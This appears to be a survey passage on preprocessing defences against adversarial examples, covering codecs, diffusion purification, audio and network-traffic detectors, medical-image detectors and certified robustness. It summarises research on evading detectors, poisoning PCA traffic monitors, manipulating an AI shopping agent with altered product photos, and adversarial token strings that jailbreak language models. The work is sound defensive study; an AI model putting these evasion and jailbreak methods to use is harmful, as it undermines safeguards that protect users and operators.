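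Learned codecs are not always better than older ones, even when the attacker is unaware of the defence. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), which compressed face images to between 512 and 1,024 bytes, JPEG2000 removed perturbations best in almost every test. When the perturbations were large, the study's own learned codecs were the worst at removing them at 512 bytes.

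A learned codec also gives the attacker another neural network to attack. The review *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) describes attacks that use the codec's gradients to ruin the rebuilt image, and notes that the damage can carry over to systems that receive that image.

### Does realism make a codec harder to attack?

A second paper by Räber, Aczel and colleagues, *Keep It Real* (2025), re-examined their earlier claims with stronger attacks and more codecs. Two of the codecs, MRIC and CRDR, have a setting that raises or lowers realism within the same model, which allows a much cleaner comparison than HiFiC against ELIC. The attacks included PGD with gradients through the codec, BPDA with the identity function, and BPDA with a neural network that imitates the codec. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under attacks with a budget of 4/255 and ten steps.

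| Codec | No attack | Attacker ignores the codec | Strongest informed attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior (low realism) | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC (high realism) | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% |
| ELIC (low realism) | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 51.0% | 26.7% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% |
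| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |

Increasing realism made both adjustable codecs harder to attack. Better accuracy on clean images explains only part of the gain, because the classifier also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack. With CRDR, that share rose from 35% at low realism to 56% at high realism, and with MRIC it rose from 51% to 62%. Realism is not the only factor, though, since ELIC was not trained for realism and still did better than HiFiC at this budget.

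Ten steps is a short attack. Räber and colleagues also ran attacks of up to 400 steps against CRDR on 5,000 images, and these reduced its accuracy considerably.

| Budget | Low realism, 10 steps | Low realism, 400 steps | High realism, 10 steps | High realism, 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 26.4% | 19.6% | 46.1% | 36.9% |
| 4/255 | 16.2% | 7.7% | 36.1% | 19.2% |
| 8/255 | 8.6% | 1.5% | 24.4% | 6.5% |
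| 16/255 | 3.8% | 0.3% | 13.9% | 1.3% |

High realism still helps under the longer attack, but the protection is modest. This also weakens the paper's comparison with adversarial training, where CRDR scores 35.9% after ten steps, slightly above the 33.2% of an adversarially trained network. When the researchers placed CRDR in front of 11 leading robust classifiers, it lowered the accuracy of every one.

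### Gradients that a codec hides

A test that uses a codec's own gradients can be very misleading, as results for the Hyperprior codec show. PGD with those gradients did not reduce accuracy, which was 78.8% under attack and 78.7% without one. PGD was equally ineffective with random numbers in place of the gradients. An attack that ignored the codec reduced accuracy to 48.8%, and BPDA with the imitation network reduced it to 1.0%.

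CRDR does not fail in this way. Gradients through the codec gave strong attacks, and accuracy approached zero as the attack budget grew. Räber and colleagues also measured how unevenly the classifier's loss changes around an image, because uneven changes make gradients unreliable. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.054 for the undefended classifier, 0.334 with CRDR at low realism and 0.316 at high realism.

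They concluded that realism itself does not hide gradients, and these measurements support that. But both versions of CRDR make the loss about six times as uneven as it is without a codec, so some hiding remains. At high realism and a budget of 8/255, attacks using gradients from a different realism setting reduced accuracy to 21.2%, while attacks using the codec's own gradients reduced it to 23.9%. Borrowed gradients should not work better if the true ones are fully reliable, so the remaining robustness may be partly due to imperfect attacks.

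The earlier paper got its most impressive result by compressing each Imagenette picture with JPEG several times in a row and computing the attack through every round. At a budget of 8/255, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 21.1% with one round to 92.7% with five and 98.9% with 20. *Keep It Real* found that accuracy dropped significantly when the attacker computed gradients through fewer rounds than the defence used, and attributed most of this gain to hidden gradients too.

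The arithmetic of JPEG suggests why. After one round, the coefficients are already close to multiples of their quantisation steps, so another round at the same quality barely changes the image and should add little protection, but it can shrink the gradient to almost nothing. With Shin and Song's approximation, a coefficient 0.3 of a step from the nearest multiple has a derivative of 0.27 in the first round. The approximation leaves it only 0.027 of a step away, so its derivative in the second round is about 0.002. After a few rounds, hardly any gradient reaches the attacker.

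### Cleaning with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds enough random noise to an input to mask a small perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Lee and Kim defeated it in 2023 and proposed an improved version, but Räber and colleagues note that Lee and Kim tested this version only against the attack that had broken the original. When Räber and colleagues ran a small test using PGD with a budget of 8/255, the improved version's accuracy fell to about 20%. Lee and Kim's method takes over an hour to process 100 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR on the same graphics card, so thorough attacks on it are slow too.

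Newer versions are faster. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests one that takes about a second per pass, using it to defend an AI agent that chooses products from pictures of web-shop pages. The attacker changes one product's photo by up to 64/255, a visible amount, to make the agent choose that product. The attacker designs the change to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, but does not know about the diffusion model.

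Diffusion cleaning kept the agent's accuracy at 85.0% on 60 attacked pages and lowered it by 3 percentage points on clean ones. No setting of JPEG, added noise or colour reduction that lowered clean accuracy by 3 points or less kept accuracy on attacked pages above 40.0%. JPEG at quality 10 kept it at 68.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points. Cleaning can also erase text the agent needs to read. When Lin and colleagues shrank photographs to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels, the agent's accuracy on questions about text in them fell by 35.7 points.

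JPEG's apparent strength in the same study depended heavily on the quality settings the attacker prepared for. On photographs containing text, with an attack budget of 8/255, a differentiable version of JPEG at quality 20 kept 70.6% accuracy against attacks prepared for qualities from 60 to 95. When Lin and colleagues added an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 58.5%, even though the attacker still did not know which defence the agent used.

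## Sound, text, network traffic and medical images

JPEG compression as a defence relies on photographs containing fine detail that a classifier doesn't need, and the pixel-based PCA detector relies on directions along which clean images hardly vary. These properties differ even between image datasets. MNIST has blank borders that CIFAR-10 lacks, and classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are sensitive to different frequencies. Speech, network traffic, text and medical scans differ even more from these datasets, so a defender must determine for each which part of the input is unnecessary or predictable.

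### Speech and audio codecs

Most of the speech experiments use Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser. The software receives a recording as 16,000 numbers per second and divides these into 50 frames per second. A neural network computes the probability of each letter in each frame, and a decoder then searches for the phrase that best fits all the frames. An attacker usually wants the software to output a particular phrase, such as a command, because a spelling mistake achieves little.

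Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, measured a perturbation by how loud its peak is compared with the peak of the recording, in decibels:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|)

Carlini and Wagner computed gradients through the whole speech recogniser and used them to make it transcribe 100 recordings as wrong phrases of their choice, with ten target phrases for each recording. The attack succeeded every time. The perturbation averaged −31 decibels relative to the recording, which means its peak was about 3% of the recording's peak. They compare this to the background noise in a quiet room while someone is talking.

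MP3 is the audio counterpart of JPEG. It discards sounds that a model of human hearing predicts listeners will not notice, so by the argument in *SHIELD* it should also remove perturbations that listeners will not notice. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), some of whom also worked on *SHIELD*, tested this in *ADAGIO*. They made 500 adversarial recordings with Carlini and Wagner's attack, then passed them through MP3 or AMR, a codec designed for speech. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 1.

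| Processing | Word error rate, no attack | Word error rate, under attack | Attacker's phrase transcribed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.369 | 1.287 | 92.45% |
| AMR | 0.488 | 0.666 | 0% |
| MP3 | 0.400 | 0.780 | 0% |

The zero success rates overstate the protection, because a single wrong letter counts as a failed attack. Measured by word errors, AMR removed about 68% of the damage and MP3 about 55%. AMR also made ordinary recordings noticeably harder to transcribe. By the break-even formula for JPEG, AMR would reduce total errors only if more than 16% of recordings were adversarial, compared with 6% for MP3. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) similarly reports that MP3 reduced errors on attacked speech but increased them on speech with ordinary noise.

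Das and colleagues considered only an attacker unaware of the defence, because they said an adaptive attack would be "prohibitively slow" and often fail to converge. But the Carlini and Wagner paper that supplied their attack also describes one that survives MP3 compression. It uses BPDA, with the identity function replacing MP3 compression when gradients are computed. The perturbations were about 15 decibels louder, which makes their peak 5.6 times as high. Starting from the −31 decibel average, their peak would be about 16% of the recording's. Carlini and Wagner give no success rate for this attack.

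Compression also failed in an experiment where the attacker used it to remove a defender's perturbation. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) describes a test for telling people from bots that uses adversarial audio to stop bots' speech recognisers from transcribing it. Four codecs, including MP3 and Opus, were largely useless for removing the perturbation, though MP3 did slightly better than the others.

### Comparing two transcripts

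A defender can use the same kind of processing to build a detector. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe each recording twice, once as it arrives and once after a transformation g. They measure the difference between the two transcripts with the character error rate, the number of single-letter edits that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. If C(x) is the transcript of x, the detector flags the recording when

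CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed an altered recording as "browse to evil dot com". After the recording was transformed, DeepSpeech produced the speaker's real sentence with one letter missing. Transformations usually change the transcripts of clean recordings much less.

They tried five transformations. Three are simple: storing each sample with fewer bits, lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, and turning down the highest and lowest frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. A Mel spectrogram records the strength of each frequency band in each short slice of time, with the bands spaced to match how human hearing separates frequencies. It omits the exact alignment of the sound waves, so the software must estimate it when rebuilding the recording. Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each slice by the settings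 of a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then recreates the speech by passing random noise through that filter.

All five worked against attackers who ignored the detector. Detection accuracy was 95% to 100% for attacks meant to produce a chosen phrase, including one designed to survive the echoes of a room. It was 83% to 92% for an attack that only garbled the transcript, which is harder to detect because the result stays closer to the original transcript.

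An informed attacker needs both transcripts to match the target phrase τ, and so minimises

ℓ(x + δ, τ) + ℓ(g(x + δ), τ)

where ℓ is the recogniser's loss for that phrase. The identity function was a good enough stand-in for g with reduced bits and filtering, but it failed with the Mel spectrogram and LPC. Hussain and colleagues wrote differentiable versions of those two. The table shows their results on a scale where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767.

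| Transformation | Largest change allowed | Average change used | Relative loudness | Detector's AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 45% |
| Fewer bits | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 11% |
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 31% |
| Mel spectrogram | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 97% |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 94% |
| Mel spectrogram | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 48% |
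| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 21% |

Quiet perturbations defeated the simple transformations. To defeat the other two, the attacker needed a perturbation more than 25 times as large as for the undefended recogniser, which a listener would clearly hear. Hussain and colleagues give two reasons why these two were harder to defeat. First, the perturbation has to survive in a description of the audio that keeps little except speech, so the attacker has to change something close to the spoken sounds. Second, the attack has to produce the right letter in every frame of both versions of the audio, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to produce only one label.

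This result is much better than JPEG's against informed attackers, but it rests on one attack, which weighted its two loss terms equally. An earlier audio detector compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript. It passed its designers' own adaptive tests, but Hussain and colleagues report that other researchers then fooled it every time. Some attackers may also accept an audible perturbation. Hussain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, *Devil's Whisper*, that hid commands in music and played them through loudspeakers to commercial voice assistants.

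### Traffic on a backbone network

PCA was used to detect anomalies in computer networks well before anyone applied it to adversarial images. In *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004) looked for sudden changes in traffic on two backbone networks, which carry data between cities. One network had 41 links and the other 49, and they used measurements taken on each link every ten minutes for a week. A jump in traffic between two cities affects every link on its route, but it can be hard to see on any single busy link.

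Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so three or four principal components captured the vast majority of the variance. The detector computes the reconstruction error, which is the length of the residual left after reconstructing the traffic from these components, and raises an alarm if the error is above a threshold. Lakhina and colleagues report that the method consistently found the largest anomalies with very few false alarms.

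The score resembles the image detector's, but the attacker is in a weaker position. The image detector ignores most directions, and the attacker can change any pixel. The traffic detector ignores only about four of 41, and an attacker who floods a target with traffic can add it only to the links on the way there. If a is the direction of that route, as a vector of length 1, and b is the size of the flood, then the flood contributes a residual of length

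b sin θ

where θ is the angle between a and the space spanned by the leading components. The route fixes a, so the attacker cannot simply keep the perturbation within the leading components. The remaining option is to make θ smaller by moving the components.

### Tilting the components

Traffic patterns change, so an operator has to refit the components regularly, for example on the previous week's data. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) simulated an attacker who controls one entry point to the network. During the training week, this attacker sends useless traffic, or chaff, along the route of the planned flood. PCA picks the directions with the most variance, whatever its source.

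Suppose the weakest leading component has a variance of 4, and the route is perpendicular to all the leading components and has a variance of 1. If the attacker adds chaff that varies independently of the other traffic and has a variance of 4 along the route, the route's variance rises to 5. The route then replaces the weakest leading component, θ falls from 90° to zero, and a flood of any size leaves no residual. In practice, the attacker only has to tilt the components enough to keep the residual below the threshold.

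Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on data from Abilene, an American research network that Lakhina and colleagues had also used. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. When the chaff increased average traffic on the poisoned links by 4%, it missed twice as many, and with a 10% increase it missed 24%. In the more effective of two methods, the attacker added chaff in proportion to a chosen power of the amount by which existing traffic exceeded its average. Adding chaff gradually worked better still. When traffic grew by only 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. Using more principal components did not help the detector.

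The group responded by changing how the detector measures variation. Variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme values can dominate it. The values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of 2, but replacing the last with 100 raises the variance to about 1,617. The median distance from the median is 1 in both cases. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) built a detector on robust statistics of this general kind, which limit the influence of extreme values.

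*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that poisoning had little effect on the robust detector. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, who helped design the detector, add in *Integrity Attack Case Study* (2019) that it also raised significantly fewer false alarms than ordinary PCA on poisoned data. Robust statistics have a limit, however, because a median protects against extreme values only while they make up less than half of the data.

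In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved limits on poisoning for a simpler detector, which flags any measurement too far from a running average. If each new measurement has a weight of 1/n in that average, and the detector accepts only measurements within a distance r of it, one poisoned measurement can move the average by at most r/n. An attacker with an unlimited supply of poisoned measurements can still move it as far as necessary. Suitable limits, such as a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic, put a strict upper bound on how far the attacker can move the average in total.

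PCA is also hard to use on traffic when nobody is poisoning the data. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, analysed a week of traffic from two backbones and found the method difficult to tune. Newer detectors can depend just as much on their setting. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes two that monitor the time between packets, because the attack they were designed for changes nothing else. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who altered other features could evade them, that other networks would probably need new thresholds, and that the tests assumed an attacker who did not know about the detectors. It also reports that the attack lost some of its effect when the altered traffic was saved to a file and read back, so ordinary data handling can disrupt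 a fragile perturbation in network traffic too.

### Text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. An attacker can replace one token with another but cannot change a token by 1%, so there are no small changes for rounding to remove. Many attacks instead add a string of tokens to a request that the model should refuse. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain et al., 2023) examines three counterparts to the image defences: perplexity filters, paraphrasing and retokenisation.

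A perplexity filter is a detector. It uses a language model to measure how improbable a text of n tokens is:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Automated searches often produce strings that look like gibberish and have a much higher perplexity. The filter, like a check on the minor components of an image, detects patterns that ordinary data almost never contain.

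The filter can miss a short string added to a long, normal request. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens have a probability of 1/20 each, and 20 added tokens have a probability of 1/5,000 each. The perplexity of the whole text is about 60, while that of the added tokens alone is 5,000. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a filter that examines the text one window at a time.

They tried to evade the filter by including perplexity in the attack's loss, but the search methods then available were not good enough. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about gradient-based attacks as of late 2023, and adds that legitimate requests rarely have a high perplexity. Better search methods might still produce fluent adversarial text. Strict perplexity filters still stop some attacks, but *MemPoison* (2026) finds that they are less effective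 against newer ones unless the defender accepts a noticeable loss of usefulness.

Paraphrasing is an input transformation in which a second language model rewrites each request before the main model sees it. This discards the exact wording, on the assumption that the user's meaning survives and the attacker's added string does not. On two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing reduced the attack's success rate almost to its level without the added string. Retokenisation keeps the wording but splits words into smaller tokens than usual, so the main model receives a different sequence from the one the attacker prepared.

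Exact wording sometimes matters, for instance when a user wants a sentence proofread. Jain and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered the quality of the model's answers, and recommended applying it mainly to requests that a detector has flagged. A false alarm then leads to a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal. They also concluded that an attacker with full access to the models could defeat paraphrasing using existing search methods.

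### Medical scans

Detectors that struggle on ordinary photographs can do extremely well on medical images. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked classifiers for eye disease in photographs of the retina, lung disease in chest X-rays, and skin cancer in close-up photographs. With a budget of 1/255, three iterative attacks reduced accuracy to below 1% on all three kinds of image.

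The adversarial images were also very easy to detect. One detector measures how close an image's hidden features are to those of training images in the same class. Its AUROC was above 99% for every attack on every dataset. On ordinary photographs, such detectors often score below 80% against some of the same attacks. A simple classifier trained on the hidden features alone scored above 98% and also worked on kinds of attack it had not been trained on. The skin-cancer test set had only 107 images, but the other two had well over a thousand.

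Ma and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task. A network trained to detect one kind of lesion responds to only a small part of the scan, so its features for clean images are simple and similar. The attacks shifted the network's attention to regions unrelated to the lesion, which made the features stand out. On a photograph of a cat, by contrast, attention only moved from the ear to the face. Ordinary attacks therefore leave unnecessary traces in the healthy tissue around a lesion, much as they do in the blank border of MNIST images. Ma and colleagues warned that an attack using the diseased regions might not leave such traces.

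Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, looked more closely at where the features move. In a network with two classes, let zᵢ be a feature in the layer before the output, wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ its weights for the two classes, and p₁ the probability of the class that the attacker wants. The gradient of the attacker's loss is

∂J/∂zᵢ = (1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

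The weights are constant, so every step pushes the features in the same direction and only the strength varies. After many steps, the features are far from those of any clean scan.

This holds for any two-class network with such an output layer, so it cannot by itself explain why scans differ from photographs. Yao and colleagues examined the difference more directly in a second experiment, using an attack with a budget of 1/256 to raise the average activation in a late layer as far as possible. The average rose more than fivefold on retina images, from 0.375 to 2.048, and by about 40% on CIFAR-10, from 0.190 to 0.264.

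An attacker who can move the features that far can also move them back among the normal ones. Yao and colleagues modelled the features of clean scans at each layer as one or more bell-shaped clusters, with centre μ and covariance matrix Σ, and added a penalty to the attack for each layer:

(λ/2) (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

Here f(x) is the layer's features, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the most likely cluster, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression is proportional to the squared distance from the cluster's centre after whitening, so the attack minimises a quantity similar to the one an anomaly detector measures. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors against iterated FGSM with a budget of 1/256, with and without the penalty.

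| Detector | Retina, ordinary attack | Retina, with penalty | X-ray, ordinary attack | X-ray, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to training images | 99.0% | 74.2% | 100% | 73.1% |
| Whitened distance from normal features | 99.6% | 6.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Local dimensionality of features | 99.8% | 78.3% | 100% | 48.6% |
| SVM trained on features | 99.5% | 28.6% | 100% | 16.7% |
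| Neural network trained on features | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 31.8% |

The altered scans still fooled the classifier on 99.5% of retina images and 90.9% of X-rays. An AUROC of zero means the altered X-rays looked more normal than the clean ones. An operator could flag scans that look suspiciously typical, but an attacker could then weaken the penalty until the altered scans' scores were about average.

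The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker knew only the network's architecture. With a budget of 4/256 on retina images, it fooled the classifier 68% of the time, and the whitened-distance detector's AUROC fell from 100% to 9.1%. A larger budget made detection harder because it gave the attacker more room to adjust the features. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* finds the opposite for ordinary attacks on cancer images, where larger perturbations are easier to detect than smaller ones. The effect of a larger perturbation on detection therefore depends on whether the attacker uses part of it to evade the detector.

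Later attacks take both approaches. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) extends the penalty to three-dimensional scans, while *LatAtk* concentrates on the lesion, as Ma and colleagues anticipated.

### Patches and other large changes

Even on ordinary photographs, compression helps only against perturbations that are small at each pixel. In a patch attack, the attacker can change pixels by any amount within a limited area, for example by putting a printed sticker on an object. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 image.

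JPEG's rounding has little effect on changes of this size. If a patch brightens an 8 by 8 block by 100 grey levels, the coefficient for the block's average brightness rises by 800. At quality 50 that is 50 quantisation steps, so the whole change survives. Defences based on the off-manifold hypothesis don't help either, because a photograph of a street sign with a sticker on it is a natural photograph.

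Strong compression can still disrupt a patch, as it did in the robot experiments in *DRIFT*. An attacker can avoid some of this disruption by using larger shapes and smoother colours, which JPEG preserves well because people would notice their loss. Compression helps even less when slightly rotating an object makes a classifier fail, because the compressed image shows the object at the same angle.

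## Mathematical limits and certified exceptions

A classifier f with a fixed transformation g in front of it is itself a classifier, h(x) = f(g(x)). An attacker who knows both parts can attack h like any other classifier, so the transformation helps against that attacker only if h is more robust than f. This is mathematically possible, but a defender who puts a filter in front of a fragile classifier still has to make h robust.

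For h to be correct on every input within ε of an image x, f must be correct on g's output for each of those inputs. This is easier if g brings inputs closer together. Suppose g never multiplies the distance between two inputs by more than L, and f is correct on everything within r of g(x). Then h is correct on everything within r/L of x. Projection onto the leading principal components has L = 1, because a perturbation along those components keeps its full length. JPEG has no finite L, because its output jumps at every rounding boundary.

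### Turning a detector into a classifier

A detector only has to detect that something is wrong with an input, not recover the right class. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, with unlimited computation, this seemingly easier task can be done robustly for perturbations at most twice as large as those that classification can handle.

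Tramèr treats the detector and the classifier behind it as one system that outputs either a class or a rejection. The system is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either outputs the right class or rejects the input. Requiring the system to classify x correctly excludes one that rejects everything.

Such a system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an input x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

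1. Run the system on x̂. If it outputs a class, output the same class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and output the class of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the system is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. The search in step 2 cannot fail, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different input x′, but by the triangle inequality

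d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system is robust at distance ε and accepts x′, so it must give x′ the right class.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input with a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. When an attacker moves x by up to ε, the midpoint between the original and attacked images is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so if it mislabels the attacked image, the two labels differ and the detector rejects that image. But the detector also rejects clean images too close to a decision boundary,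 so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy.

Both proofs need a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Researchers usually measure a patch attack by the number of adjacent pixels the patch covers. This measure does not obey the inequality, so the results do not extend to patches.

### Checking published claims

The reduction provides a quick check on a detector's published results. If a detector has 75% robust accuracy at some perturbation budget, then there is a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, though it may be slow. If the best known classifiers are far below this, either the detector implies a breakthrough in robust classification or its reported accuracy is wrong.

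Many papers report only error rates, which Tramèr converts into a robust accuracy of at least

1 − (clean error + false positive rate + false negative rate)

Raghuram and colleagues tested a detector on CIFAR-10 in 2021 with L2 perturbations of up to 4. Its error rates were at most 5%, 20% and 19%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at half that budget. On MNIST, the same group used a budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could often substitute a real digit of a different class.

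Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier far better than any then known. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results imply a robust accuracy of at least 76% for changes of up to 10/255, while the best ImageNet classifier had 30% at 5/255. The comparison is rough because they used the smaller Tiny-ImageNet. They also tested mainly attacks that ignored the detector, whereas Tramèr treats such results as claims about every attack within the budget. Most of the 12 detectors fail the check because their designers only showed that the detectors caught particular attacks, which is much easier than catching all of them.

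A detector can pass the check and still not work. Roth and colleagues' 2019 detector passed because its claimed robust accuracy of 66% at 8/255 was well below the best classifier's 79% at 4/255. But *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists a later attack that succeeded against it every time.

The reduction does not rule out a fast robust detector, even if no fast robust classifier exists. Step 2 searches a space of thousands of dimensions for an input that a neural network accepts, and no known method does this reliably in a reasonable time. Tramèr doubts that slower computation would make classifiers much more robust, because adversarially trained networks can already classify all of their CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack. They fail on new images, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power, and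 the constructed classifier uses no more data than the detector. This argument concerns current methods and is not part of the proof, and Tramèr acknowledges that the question is open.

Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely fit the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a separate, efficient certified detector had 37% at up to 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

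### Training a model to tolerate random changes

Gao and colleagues repeated published attacks on five defences that transform each input at random, using one random draw per step instead of the 10 to 1,000 that the original attacks averaged with EOT. After they adjusted the size and number of steps, the attacks still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Against Guo and colleagues' transformations, 99% success took 1,000 gradients, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. An attack with many small steps already averages over the random draws, so most of these defences were not random enough to need EOT.

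More randomness makes the attack harder but also causes more mistakes on clean images. Defenders usually respond by training the classifier on transformed images, as Das and colleagues did with JPEG. The goal is invariance, which means that

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every transformation t and every input x

where F is the predicted class. But if a classifier were perfectly invariant, any adversarial example that fooled it without the transformation would also fool it with the transformation, so the defence would have no effect.

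Gao and colleagues work through a case in which each input is a single number. The two classes have bell-shaped distributions with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the undefended classifier uses the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 to each input. Retraining moves the decision boundary to match, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness. With a standard deviation of 1 for the added number and a perturbation budget of 0.5, their formulas give these results:

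| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Random shift, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of initially correct answers that stay correct under attack. By this measure, the random shift helps at first, but the benefit shrinks with retraining and disappears with voting. The shift never improves accuracy under attack when all inputs are counted. The apparent gain arises because the measure excludes inputs that the noisier classifier already gets wrong before the attack.

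They prove that in this setting, protection always falls as invariance rises. For images, the evidence is experimental. On Imagenette, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, they tested up to six random transformations from BaRT, a defence that nobody broke for three years. Training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

Random preprocessing can hinder an attacker who can send only a few queries. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) report in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that they found no evidence that it works against white-box attacks, except for randomised smoothing.

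### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and outputs the most common answer. The noise η is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value, and the smoothed classifier is

s(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

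R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. Here p_A is the probability of the most common class, p_B is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If only p_A is known, p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof depends on how much two clouds of noise overlap. When an attacker moves x by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. If δ is short compared with σ, most of the copies could have come from either cloud, so the vote cannot change much. In the worst case, the probability of the leading class falls to

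Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For example, if σ = 0.25 and 99% of the noisy copies get the same class, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.25 could reduce that class's share to 91% at worst. If only 90% of the copies agree, R is 0.32.

Smoothing is consistent with Gao and colleagues' argument. In their one-dimensional classifier, it proves how far an input is from the decision boundary but does not move the boundary. For an input of 0.7 and σ = 0.5, the probability of a positive sign is Φ(1.4), so R is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, exactly the distance to the boundary.

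### Putting a denoiser in front

Early versions of randomised smoothing needed specially trained classifiers because ordinary ones do badly on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used existing models. They add noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model, classify the result and repeat. The randomised smoothing proof holds for any base classifier f, including a denoiser followed by a standard classifier. The method is therefore a preprocessing defence with a guarantee, which diffusion purification methods such as DiffPure lack.

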